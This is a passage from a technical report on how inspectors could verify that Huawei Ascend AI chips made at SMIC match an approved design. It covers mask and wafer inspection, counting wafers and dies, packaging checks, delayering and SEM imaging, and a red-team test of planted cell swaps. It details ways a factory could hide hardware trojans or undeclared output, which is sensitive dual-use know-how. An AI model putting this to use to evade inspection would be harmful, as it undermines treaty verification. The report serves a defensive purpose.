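For this they need the correction software and the factory's settings. Synopsys, an American company that sells such software, describes running it with recipes specific to each customer. These recipes are the factory's trade secrets, so Huawei's cooperation alone would not be enough. Inspectors would also need the factory's process design kit, the rules and files for designing chips to be made there. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) counts SMIC among the few advanced chipmakers that can see much of their customers' designs, so SMIC should have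 most of what the inspectors need.

Inspectors could also start from the masks, simulate what each would print and compare the result with the approved layout. They would need an accurate model of the exposure process, but not the recipe. If the factory supplies the model, inspectors can test it by choosing patterns for the factory to print and measuring the results. SMIC prints its densest layers with several masks in turn, so inspectors would have to combine those masks in the simulation before making the comparison.

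### Inspecting the masks

Mask shops already have machines for finding defects. SPTS, part of the American equipment maker KLA, lists two ways of using them. In die-to-die inspection, the machine compares two copies of the chip on the same mask. This is good for finding dirt and random damage, but it misses any change that appears in both copies. In die-to-database inspection, the machine compares the mask with a design file, which can expose a deliberate change as long as the inspectors supply the file.

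Optical machines can detect defects of about 50 to 60 nm, according to a guide from the inspection software company Averroes. Electron-beam machines can detect defects below 20 nm but are too slow to cover a full mask. The lens shrinks the mask pattern to a quarter of its size, so a 60 nm defect on the mask is 15 nm wide on the wafer. SMIC's machines cannot print lines much narrower than 40 nm in one exposure, so the main shapes on its masks are at least 150 nm wide. An optical machine should therefore find an added wire or a missing connection, though it might miss a slight change in a line's width.

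Inspecting the masks would take a reasonable amount of time. Slides from the International EUVL Symposium (2013) gave an inspection time of about two hours for a 10 by 10 centimetre area on one KLA machine. A full mask pattern is about a third larger, so a set of 100 masks would take that machine about eleven days. Inspectors would have to repeat the work for each revised mask.

False alarms are harder to deal with. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Curvilinear Masks Push The Limits Of Inspection And Metrology*, Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron says that inspection can produce large numbers of nuisance detections, which software must filter. If the factory sets the filter, it can also filter out a deliberate change, so inspectors need the raw images. Germain Fenger of Synopsys adds that mask makers often forbid certain shapes because they cannot inspect them. The two states could agree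 to forbid such shapes in the security module and its connections.

Inspectors also have to make sure that the factory uses the masks they examined. They could give each mask an identifier, seal it in storage and log every time someone loads it into a machine. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a factory can evade a check of a few chips by altering only part of a batch, but needs a separate mask to do so. Counting the masks therefore helps too, and an unexplained extra one is a serious warning. Factories keep spares and replace damaged masks, so inspectors would have to examine and register the spares and replacements as well.

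### Checking wafers during production

A factory can also change a chip without altering a mask, for example by adjusting how much of a chemical it implants in the silicon. To find such changes, inspectors have to look at the wafers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests examining a sample of chips partway through production. Inspectors can then see each layer before the next one covers it, whereas a laboratory has to strip a finished chip layer by layer. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) reports that production usually takes about three months. A busy factory therefore has wafers at almost every stage on any given day.

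The table sets out the main checks.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss | What the factory controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical scans between steps | Shapes that differ from one die to the next | A change repeated in every die | Machine settings, comparison images and alarm filters |
| Electron-beam scans between steps | Smaller changes, including some broken or unintended connections | Anything outside the small areas scanned | Choice of areas and stored images |
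| Test structures between dies | Process changes that affect the whole wafer | A change confined to circuits inside the dies | Design of the structures and measuring equipment |
| Electrical tests before cutting | Missing functions, wrong responses and unusual power use | A function that responds only to a rare input | Test program, pass marks and results |
| Wafers withdrawn without notice | Physical changes that a laboratory can detect | Changes to other wafers, or later in production | Records of which wafers were on the line |

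Optical scans are fast because they usually compare neighbouring dies. Inspectors can make them more useful by comparing the wafer with an image simulated from the approved layout. Electron beams show finer detail, but fully scanning every wafer would halt production, so it makes more sense to scan only the security module and its connections, with inspectors choosing the exact spots after the wafer reaches the machine.

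The test structures are simple transistors and wires in the narrow strips where a saw will later separate the dies. Factories measure them to check that the process is stable. These measurements are a good way to detect a wafer-wide change in the implanted chemicals, but they do not show whether the circuits next to the test structures are correct.

For the electrical tests, fine needles touch each die's contacts while a machine runs a test program. Inspectors should write part of that program, because one written by the factory could leave the altered function untested. They also need the complete results to count the good and bad dies.

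Inspectors can check the factory's machines by inserting wafers with known defects and seeing whether the machines report them. They can also repeat some of the measurements on their own equipment. Testing a withdrawn wafer relies least on the factory's equipment, since inspectors can seal the wafer on the spot and take it to a laboratory they trust.

### Overseeing the factory

Physical inspection of chip factories is already feasible, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose a more permanent arrangement. They have in mind chiefly the small security processor that would accompany each AI chip, and their main measures are these:

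- Manufacturing machines would make only the approved design, unless a representative of an international body authorised another one.
- At least one observer from each major bloc would be on site at all times, and security cameras would run continuously.
- Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip, preferably the international body, several member states or both.
- Chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen test sites, so that a corrupt line could not count on reaching a corrupt tester.

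They would also control access to the buildings, check staff for links to intelligence agencies and ship parts in packaging that reveals tampering. Intelligence agencies and other outside teams would receive rewards for compromising the process.

An attacker would then have to tamper with several machines unnoticed, steer the altered chips to a test site under its control and hope that later sampling missed them. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely difficult, even for a small number of chips. Their judgment is convincing if the attacker is an outsider or a few disloyal employees, but less so if it is a state that runs the factory. The state's engineers need no secret access to the machines, and background checks offer little protection when the state itself is the suspect. Randomly assigning chips to test sites helps only if the inspected state does not control all the sites and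 cannot predict the draw. Both sides could contribute to the draw, as with the random constants in the design.

Locking the machines also gets harder when the inspected state builds them. A printing machine will print whatever mask someone loads, so the lock would have to recognise individual masks. SMIC uses some machines from the Dutch company ASML, which might be able to supply a lock that both sides trust. But *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment. Inspectors would have to verify a lock on a SiCarrier machine much as they verify the chip.

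SMIC's advanced lines make phone processors and other companies' AI chips as well as Ascend dies, so locking the machines to a single design would be impractical. Locking them would be much easier on a small line that made only the security processor.

### Counting wafers, dies and chips

Inspectors who have confirmed that the declared chips are sound still need to know whether the factory is making undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors compare the material entering a plant with the material leaving it, and chip inspectors could do the same with wafers and dies.

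Suppose *W* wafers finish production, each with *D* dies, and a fraction *y* of the dies work. If each chip contains two computing dies and a fraction *p* of the assembled chips work, the number of finished chips is

*N* = *W* × *D* × *y* × *p* / 2

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the Ascend 950 has two computing dies of about 400 square millimetres each. About 140 such dies fit on a standard wafer. In its production estimates, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. The table combines these figures with an assumed die yield of 30% and an invented number of wafers.

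| One month's production | Number |
|---|---|
| Wafers started, about three months earlier | 6,100 |
| Wafers broken, scrapped or withdrawn by inspectors | 100 |
| Wafers finished | 6,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | 840,000 |
| Dies that fail | 588,000 |
| Dies that work | 252,000 |
| Chips assembled, with two dies each | 126,000 |
| Assembled chips that fail | 25,200 |
| Finished chips | 100,800 |

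Each wafer yields about 17 finished chips. Epoch AI considers $20,000 a reasonable price for the faster version, the 950DT, so each withdrawn wafer means about $340,000 in lost sales.

If the real yield is 35% and the factory declares 30%, it has 42,000 undeclared working dies a month, enough for another 16,800 finished chips. In six months it could make 100,800 chips, just above the top of Baker's range for a serious violation. Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, so if Baker's range refers to chips like the H100, the state would need about a year.

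Outsiders could not easily dispute the declared 30%, because published yield estimates for SMIC vary widely. The consultant Sam Wang, quoted by Lapedus in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, put the yields of three Huawei chips at 25% to 46% on a 7 nm-class process and 15% to 36% on a 5 nm-class process. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relays an estimate of 30% for the end of 2025, with about 7,000 wafers a month going mainly to Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg figure of about 20% for the largest dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer.

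Some of this variation comes from die size, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and calculates 12% for a die of 800 square millimetres. The formula *y* = 0.7^(*A*/137), where *y* is the yield and *A* is the die area in square millimetres, gives about 35% for a die the size of the 950's. That estimate depends on the assumed 70%, and none of these figures is a published measurement of the 950.

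The same 6,000 wafers would give 67,200 finished chips at a 20% yield and 117,600 at a 35% yield, a difference of 50,400 chips a month. Inspectors who saw only the wafers going in would have to accept any declaration between those two totals as plausible.

Yield matters much less if inspectors count every die, including the bad ones. In the example, all 840,000 dies must end up either in a package or in the scrap, so removing 42,000 for secret use would leave the count noticeably short. The factory could instead label those dies as failures and retrieve them later. One in 14 of the supposed failures would then work, and inspectors could discover this by retesting a random sample.

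They should still have all the scrap destroyed, because a die that fails the factory's test can remain useful. AI chips contain many copies of the same computing circuits, and a die with a few faulty copies can often run with those switched off. Aarne and Petrie want failed devices sent to a trusted facility for destruction. The same rule should apply to failed packages, which in this example contain 50,400 dies that worked before assembly.

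A complete count of dies is useful only if inspectors know about all the wafers, and outside estimates of SMIC's capacity disagree even more than those of its yield. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (February 2026) cited a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that put China's current output below 20,000, apparently also a month. At the example's yields, an uncertainty of 25,000 wafers a month would amount to 420,000 chips a month, provided there was enough memory for them.

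On-site monitoring could narrow this down a lot. Baker suggests installing instruments on the machines or their power supply, tracking purchases of materials and checking everything that leaves the site. Inspectors would also compare the building with its plans to look for secret rooms. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of printing machines. For instance, if each wafer needs 60 exposures, 20 machines that each make 200 exposures an hour for 600 hours a month could complete at most 40,000 wafers a month. This limit doesn't depend on yield, but it is too loose to reveal a few thousand extra Ascend wafers on a line that also makes phone chips.

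Memory provides a separate check. A 96-gigabyte 950DT uses four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each a pile of memory dies. If all the chips in the example were of this type, the 126,000 assembled would need 504,000 stacks, and the undeclared ones another 84,000. Epoch AI considers this memory the main limit on Huawei's production, so missing stacks should be easier to notice than missing dies. The check is weaker for the slower 950PR, which seems to use a more plentiful kind of memory. Inspectors would also have to look inside imported parts, because companies have supplied high-bandwidth memory to China on chips that did not otherwise work, according to Patel and colleagues.

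The count also needs an accurate starting stock. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million two-die chips before packaging losses. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026, but an inspector would want to confirm in person that it is gone.

The inspectors must also look beyond SMIC, because Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of factories that they believe Huawei owns and operates. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think that nobody can currently make frontier AI chips in a covert factory, because such factories are too large and complex to hide, so it is reasonable to start with known sites. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop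 production at any of these sites where inspectors cannot track it.

### Joining dies and memory

The packaging plant mounts the dies and memory on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon that contains only wiring. A picture said to show the 950PR has two computing dies in the middle, with what appear to be communication dies beside them and memory above and below. Someone at the plant could replace one of these parts with a lookalike or add a part that is not in the design. The package would then not be the one the inspectors approved, even if a computing die inside it matched the design exactly.

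Experts disagree about whether packaging is a stage where a hardware trojan can be inserted. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* includes it among the vulnerable stages. The NIST white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) restricts trojans to the stages before packaging. The narrower view makes sense for a single die, whose circuits are complete by then. The broader view is safer for a chip like the Ascend 950, because the package determines how several pieces of silicon work together.

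The best time to inspect a package is just before the plant closes it, when the parts are still visible. Inspectors can photograph each assembly and compare the number and position of its parts with the approved drawing. They also need to know where each part came from. The tested dies could travel from the factory to the packaging plant in sealed trays, with a record of each die's position on its wafer. If each chip uses two computing dies, a plant that received 252,000 of them and assembled 126,000 chips should have none left over.

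The interposer and the memory need their own checks. Inspectors can compare the interposer's masks with its approved layout and, if it is designed to contain only wiring, confirm that it has no transistors. High-bandwidth memory is more complicated because each stack normally sits on a base die with its own circuits, and reviewers would have to treat that die as part of the design.

Packages will become harder to inspect if Huawei starts stacking its computing dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding and plans to bring to the Ascend line in 2030. Bonding would hide the connections between the two dies, so inspectors would have to examine both dies beforehand and watch the plant join them.

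### Where to spend money on security

In a June 2025 white paper, Rekhi and colleagues rate the danger of a hardware trojan according to which parties in the supply chain collude. The rating is 10 when all the relevant parties are involved, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. They consider the designer more dangerous because it knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by chance. A manufacturer working alone has to add something to a finished layout, which is easier to detect.

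These ratings are judgments on a relative scale, so a 10 does not mean an attack is certain or twice as likely as a 5. They still support prioritizing a careful design review over factory oversight if inspectors cannot do both. The white paper also treats testing as critical because a corrupt tester could release chips that nobody had really checked, which strengthens the case for testing by another party.

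The ratings help less with a state-made chip, because the threat starts at 10 and inspectors can only make each party's work visible, not remove anyone from the conspiracy.

Owning or sponsoring a trusted factory, instead of inspecting someone else's, has proved expensive for the United States. Trippel and colleagues note that in 2005 the US government identified untrusted foundries as the most significant weakness in its microelectronics supply chain. The Defense Department's Trusted Foundry programme relied heavily on IBM's American factories, which GlobalFoundries took over in 2015. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process, and the programme lost its expected source of the most advanced chips. In 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips securely for national security customers.

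The largest expense is keeping a factory up to date. Trippel and colleagues cite an estimate of $15 billion to $20 billion for a leading-edge factory in 2020, which they think even many states cannot afford. Designers have therefore tried to protect their chips from foundries they do not trust, for instance by filling the empty spaces where a foundry could add circuits. Trippel and colleagues analysed more than 60 layouts and found that no existing defence of this kind was complete.

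Observers cost far less than a factory. Staffing a post around the clock with one person from each side takes about five employees per side, allowing for shifts and leave. Ten posts across the mask shop, factory, packaging plant and test sites would need about 50 people from each side. Specialists and equipment would add to the cost, but the inspected state would probably object more to letting those people in than to paying for them.

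## Taking sampled chips apart and imaging their circuits

Inspectors who watch a factory still depend partly on its machines and records. They can check its work independently by picking finished chips from a data centre, taking them apart in a laboratory they trust and comparing the circuits with the approved layout. The main technique is delayering, which destroys the chip. Technicians remove its layers one at a time and photograph each one. X-ray and infrared methods can leave a chip intact, but the scanning electron microscope remains the usual instrument for seeing circuits this small.

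### Getting down to the circuits

A chip's transistors lie on the silicon at the bottom. Above them are many layers of metal wiring, each connected to the next by tiny vertical metal plugs called vias. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware and describes how laboratories reach these layers.

Technicians first remove the package. Most chips have plastic packages, which acid dissolves. An advanced package may hold several dies under a single metal lid, which technicians can mill away. They often then cut straight down through one chip to see the material and thickness of every layer. This helps them choose whether to remove each layer from the remaining chips by polishing, with chemicals or with an ion beam.

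Keeping the surface flat during polishing is difficult. The lower layers of a modern chip are each roughly 100 nm thick, while a die of 400 square millimetres is about 20 millimetres across. A slope of one part in 200,000 is enough for one edge of the image to show a different layer from the other. Polishing too far permanently ruins the layer underneath. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several copies of the same chip.

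Inspectors who only want to see the transistor level can grind and etch away the silicon from the back of the chip until they reach it, leaving the wiring on the other side in place. This is much less work than removing every layer. It shows which standard cell sits where, but not how the upper layers of wiring connect the cells, so a rerouted wire could go unnoticed.

The SEM then sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across the exposed surface and records the electrons that come off at each point. Metal usually appears bright against the material around it. Operators have to tune the microscope for each job because the best settings can differ between instruments, even for the same layer of the same chip.

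### Joining the images and matching them to the layout

An SEM sees only a small area at a time, so it photographs a layer as a grid of overlapping tiles, which software stitches together. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, the image of one small 65 nm chip consists of 4,225 tiles. Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues estimate in *Fast, Full Chip Image Stitching of Nanoscale Integrated Circuits* that one square centimetre takes about a million tiles with pixels 4 nm wide. At that rate, a 600 square millimetre die would need about six million tiles for each layer.

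Images of circuits are harder to stitch together than ordinary photographs because circuit patterns repeat. If the overlap between two tiles shows only evenly spaced parallel wires, shifting one tile sideways by one wire spacing gives an equally good match. Zhang and colleagues, funded by a US intelligence research programme, addressed this by choosing reference points from all over the overlap. These can include accidental marks such as polishing scratches, which help because they do not repeat. The team's software then adjusts the positions of many tiles together and requests a new image where tiles still don't line up.

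The finished image also has to line up with the layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues did this for four chips they had imaged from the back. They flipped the images, because a chip seen from behind is a mirror image of its layout, and then rotated them. Small stitching errors had also stretched the images slightly into trapezoids, so they corrected the perspective. They could then use the layout's coordinates to cut out a small picture of every cell, labelled with the type of cell that should be there.

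### Comparing cells and extracting circuits

Once each cell has its own picture, a computer can check whether the picture fits the label. Puschner and colleagues compared each working cell with a reference picture of the same type. If two types looked too similar, they compared only the positions of the vias. Filler cells occupy unused space and perform no logic, so the team searched them for vias, which would suggest that a working cell was there instead.

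Inspectors can also recover the netlist from the images, a process called circuit extraction. Software marks every wire, via and transistor, works out which logic function each group of transistors performs, and traces the wires between the groups. Inspectors can then run an equivalence check between the recovered netlist and the approved one. The check covers the wiring as well as the cells, and could expose a cell whose contents do not match its entry in the cell library.

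Extraction tolerates far fewer errors, however. If the software overlooks a narrow gap between two wires, it connects two signals that should be separate. Researchers often grade their software on how well it labels individual pixels, but Karadağ and colleagues point out that this does not fully reflect whether the circuit is right. Software trained on images of one chip also tends to do worse on another, and Karadağ's team expects people to keep correcting the results by hand.

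Treaty inspectors would have an advantage over most reverse engineers because they would already have the approved layout. They could use it to generate labelled images to train the software, as some researchers already do. Because the layout also shows what every wire should look like, they could compare most of the chip directly with it and do full extraction only on the security module and its connections.

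The images could also help with other parts of the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the memory that holds a chip's first start-up code, since malicious firmware might report false information about itself. They also suggest using scans to work out how many operations a chip can perform per clock tick, which would expose a false performance specification. They cite earlier research suggesting that delayering a limited part of a chip may reveal even analog trojans.

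### A public test with 40 planted differences

Puschner and colleagues split into two teams to test how well a comparison of this kind finds small changes on complete chips. The red team edited the design files for four chips, planting ten differences in each, and the blue team had to find them without knowing what or where they were. The red team edited the files because nobody can rewire a finished chip, and doing so created the same kind of mismatch.

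On each chip, four of the differences were working cells where the edited file showed only filler. The other six were working cells of a different type from the one in the file. The chips contained 3,410,580 cells in total, so the blue team was looking for about one cell in every 85,000.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells checked | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
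| Area imaged (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False positives | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 differences. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The software also flagged 517 unaltered cells, or about one in 6,600. At a minute each, one person could check them all in under nine hours.

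Debris or dust affected 161 cells across the four chips. At 28 nm, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The researchers recommend working in a clean room with microscopes designed for imaging chips. Imaging a second chip should also help, because dust is unlikely to land in the same place on both, while a change made through a mask would appear in both.

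This is good evidence that the basic method works, especially because the team published its images and software for others to test. It is much weaker evidence about how often inspectors would miss a state's changes on a modern chip. The miss rate for replaced cells at 28 nm comes from only six cells, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The red team also chose its locations at random, whereas a state would look for the replacements that are hardest to see.

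The researchers assumed an honest designer and a dishonest factory. That assumption doesn't fit an Ascend chip, but the comparison works with any layout that the inspectors have already reviewed and approved, whoever drew it. It may also need only part of that layout. In the public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the design files cover only the area containing standard cells and show the cells only as outlines.

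### Cells that look alike from the back

Poor images were an obvious possible cause of the three misses. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to find out whether the cells themselves also contributed. They found that some cells with different functions look identical from the back, most often at 28 nm.

They began by reducing each type of cell to its pattern of vias, which appear as bright dots. For each type they lined up 50 examples and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed most of the random noise. They then compared every pair of types that had the same width but different functions. The similarity score for a pair is

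similarity = (vias with a partner in the same position) / (all vias in both cells)

For example, if two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 have a partner, the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.35 | 0.373 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Pairs with a score of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Score of the tenth most similar pair | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

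The averaging had already removed most of the noise, so a score of 1 mainly reflects how the cells are drawn, and sharper images of the same kind may not help. Removing layers from the front to look at the lowest wiring would distinguish some similar cells, but Dorschel and colleagues expect the worst pairs to show little or no visible difference.

They also predict that look-alikes will become more common as chips shrink, because cells packed more tightly follow a more regular pattern. That is plausible, but the only evidence is a single 28 nm library. The three older libraries have almost the same average scores, so there is no steady trend before the jump at 28 nm. Inspectors would need the equivalent figures for SMIC's 7 nm-class cells, which nobody has published.

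Via patterns were also better for finding replaced cells. Dorschel and colleagues' software checks whether a cell fits another type better than its labelled type, and it found all 24 replaced cells in the original test, including the three the blue team missed. False positives among working cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where bright flaws in the images looked like vias. The researchers suggest using both methods together because they fail under different conditions.

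The perfect result on those 24 cells gives inspectors only limited reassurance, because the red team picked its replacements at random. When Dorschel and colleagues directly tested the five identical pairs at 28 nm, their software missed a very high share of the swaps.

One remedy is to bar look-alike cells from approved designs, since designers can nearly always build the same logic from other cells. At 28 nm, barring the nine cell types in the five identical pairs made a small test processor only 0.013% larger, worsened its timing by 0.047% and increased its power use by 0.022%. The factory could still secretly use a barred cell from its library, but the approved design would no longer contain the cell it resembles, so the swap would show up in the images.

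The two states could add this rule to the design review. If reviewers have the cell library, they can read the via positions from its files and find the look-alikes before the factory makes any chips. Starting from images takes longer, but Dorschel and colleagues analysed the 28 nm library in about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of checking by hand. The researchers also want companies that design cell libraries to guarantee a minimum visible difference between any two cells.

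Inspectors should take their reference patterns from the approved library. Puschner and colleagues took theirs from the chip under test, and Dorschel and colleagues relied on a majority of examples from that chip. Both methods depend on most cells with a given label being genuine. That is a reasonable assumption if only a few changes were planted, but a risky one if the inspected state controls the factory.

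The ban cannot help with chips that already exist. If the Ascend chips now in data centres contain look-alike cells, inspectors will have to examine those cells some other way or accept the uncertainty.

### How long a whole die would take

The chips in the public test were tiny compared with an AI chip. At 28 nm, Puschner and colleagues imaged 0.962 square millimetres in about 36 hours, or roughly 37.4 hours per square millimetre. At that pace, the time *T* that one microscope needs, in hours, is

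*T* = 37.4 × *A* × *L*

where *A* is the area in square millimetres and *L* is the number of layers. One layer of a 600 square millimetre die would take about 22,500 hours, or two and a half years. A security module of 1 square millimetre would take a day and a half.

Those figures cover only the one layer the team imaged. If a full check needed 30 images to cover the transistors, wiring and vias, the module would take about 47 days. That estimate is probably too high, since the wires in the upper layers are much wider and don't need such detailed images.

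Imaging the module alone would miss a bypass elsewhere on the die. Inspectors would need to image at least the gates that let the module control the computing arrays, and preferably the whole die.

Baker and colleagues propose speeding up the work by dividing it. A laboratory could delayer many copies of the chip, each to a different depth, and image all the layers at once. It could examine several sampled chips side by side, which it has to do anyway to remove noise. Or it could divide the imaging of a single layer, either with a multi-beam microscope or by cutting the chip into pieces for several microscopes.

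All of this takes more equipment, and working on every layer at once also takes more chips. At $20,000 for each Ascend 950DT, 30 copies would cost $600,000. Each copy also reveals only one of its layers. This works well for finding a change the factory made to every chip, but inspectors could easily miss a change to one chip if they stopped at the wrong layer.

ZEISS, the German optics company, sells a 91-beam microscope that images a square millimetre in less than two minutes with 4 nm pixels. It has photographed a 132 by 114 micrometre patch of a delayered chip in 1.5 seconds. Manufacturers quote speeds under good conditions, however, and continuous use is slower. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), 91-beam microscopes can record up to 3.6 billion pixels a second in bursts, but average only 100 to 200 million once downtime and sample changes are included.

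At 4 nm per pixel, a square millimetre contains 62.5 billion pixels, so imaging it at those average speeds takes about five to ten minutes. The table applies each speed to one layer.

| Area | One beam, at the pace of the 28 nm test | 91 beams, ZEISS's speed | 91 beams, average in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security module, 1 mm² | 1.5 days | Under 2 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Large die, 600 mm² | 2.5 years | Under 20 hours | 2 to 4 days |
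| Both computing dies of an Ascend 950, about 800 mm² | 3.4 years | Under 27 hours | 3 to 6 days |

The comparison is rough, since the public test may have used a different pixel size. The averages also come from imaging brain tissue, and a laboratory that images chips might change samples less often. Even so, the gain is large enough that imaging time need not rule out checking a whole die. Inspectors would still have to prepare a flat surface of that size and store about 38 terabytes of images for each layer.

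False positives may then become the bigger problem. At the rate of the 28 nm test, a 600 square millimetre die would produce about 225,000, which would take one person around two years to check at a minute each. The module would produce about 370, which would take about six hours. Dorschel and colleagues' method would reduce the die's total to about 67,000 if it performed as well as it did at 28 nm, but a 7 nm-class die has several times as many cells in the same area.

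Some manufacturing changes leave the visible pattern intact, so ordinary SEM images will not reveal them. More sensitive electron imaging can detect some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult to use evenly across a whole die. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that high-quality images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Pixels a quarter as wide would account for the difference, since it takes 16 times as many to cover the same area. If imaging time grew by the same factor, the single-beam scan of the module would take 25 days instead of a day and a half. Inspectors could spend that long on the module, but hardly on every die they sample.

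### What commercial laboratories have learned from Chinese chips

Most public research on delayering concerns chips much older than the current Ascend line. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on chips at 22 nm or below, and none on the newest type of transistor. They also tried to reproduce the main results behind 30 published sets of tools and data, and succeeded with seven. The public evidence is also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Several members of their team also worked on the look-alike study, and both that study and the original test came largely from the same research community in Bochum.

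Commercial laboratories work on much newer chips. Their customers include chipmakers that want to know what their competitors are doing and can pay for equipment that costs millions of dollars. TechInsights, a Canadian company, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) concludes from the chip's structure and dimensions that SMIC made it with its N+3 process, a more compact version of its 7 nm-class technology.

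TechInsights has since published a more detailed study of the Pro version of that chip, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. It covers the spacing of the transistors and wires, the size of the vias and the complete set of masks that SMIC used. Inspectors could compare a reconstruction like this with the masks the factory has declared.

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) examined the same processor and measured a minimum distance of 32.5 nm from one wire to the next. It comes from the research company SemiAnalysis, whose new laboratory in Oregon aims to compete with TechInsights, according to Tom's Hardware. A second laboratory is useful for a treaty because it can repeat a disputed measurement, although China would presumably want its own as well.

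If the wires and the gaps between them are equally wide, each wire is about 16 nm across, or four pixels in an image with 4 nm pixels. Inspectors might want finer pixels. Halving the pixel width to 2 nm would quadruple the number of pixels, so imaging one layer of a 600 square millimetre die would take the 91-beam microscope roughly 9 to 17 days of continuous use.

Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and concluded that TSMC had made the dies. It also found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. Inspectors could use the same approach to test a declaration about where a die came from, which would help them find out whether Huawei has used up its foreign stockpile.

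These teardowns show that laboratories can open advanced Chinese chips and measure their smallest features. Checking a chip against its layout takes more work. Wire spacing repeats across the chip, so an analyst can measure it from a few small areas, but one altered cell could be anywhere among hundreds of millions. The laboratories worked without Huawei's layout, which treaty inspectors would have.

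A good next step would be to repeat the red team's test on an N+3 chip, with a multi-beam microscope and replacements chosen to be hard to see. The researchers could again plant the differences in the design file, so SMIC would not have to make altered chips. But they would need at least an outline of the layout and the labels of its cells, which only Huawei could provide.

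## Testing chips without destroying them

Inspectors cannot take apart every chip in a data centre, but they could test thousands of chips without destroying them and repeat the tests a year later to look for changes. However, these tests show much less of a chip's circuits than a scanning electron microscope does.

### X-rays at synchrotrons

X-rays pass through silicon and metal, and their wavelength is thousands of times shorter than visible light's, so they can reveal fine wires buried inside a chip. A technique called ptychography produces the sharpest images. A narrow beam moves across the chip in overlapping steps, and at each step a detector records the pattern of X-rays scattered by the circuits. Every point in the chip affects several patterns, so a computer can search for the structure that would produce all of them. Scanning from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

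The beam has to be very bright, with its waves in step, which usually requires a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped particle accelerator. In 2017, Mirko Holler's team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of a processor at a resolution of 14.6 nm, according to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*. The sample was only about 10 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) across, as Robinson (2017) reports in *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution*. It had to be removed from the processor first because a whole chip blocks the beam when turned edge-on.

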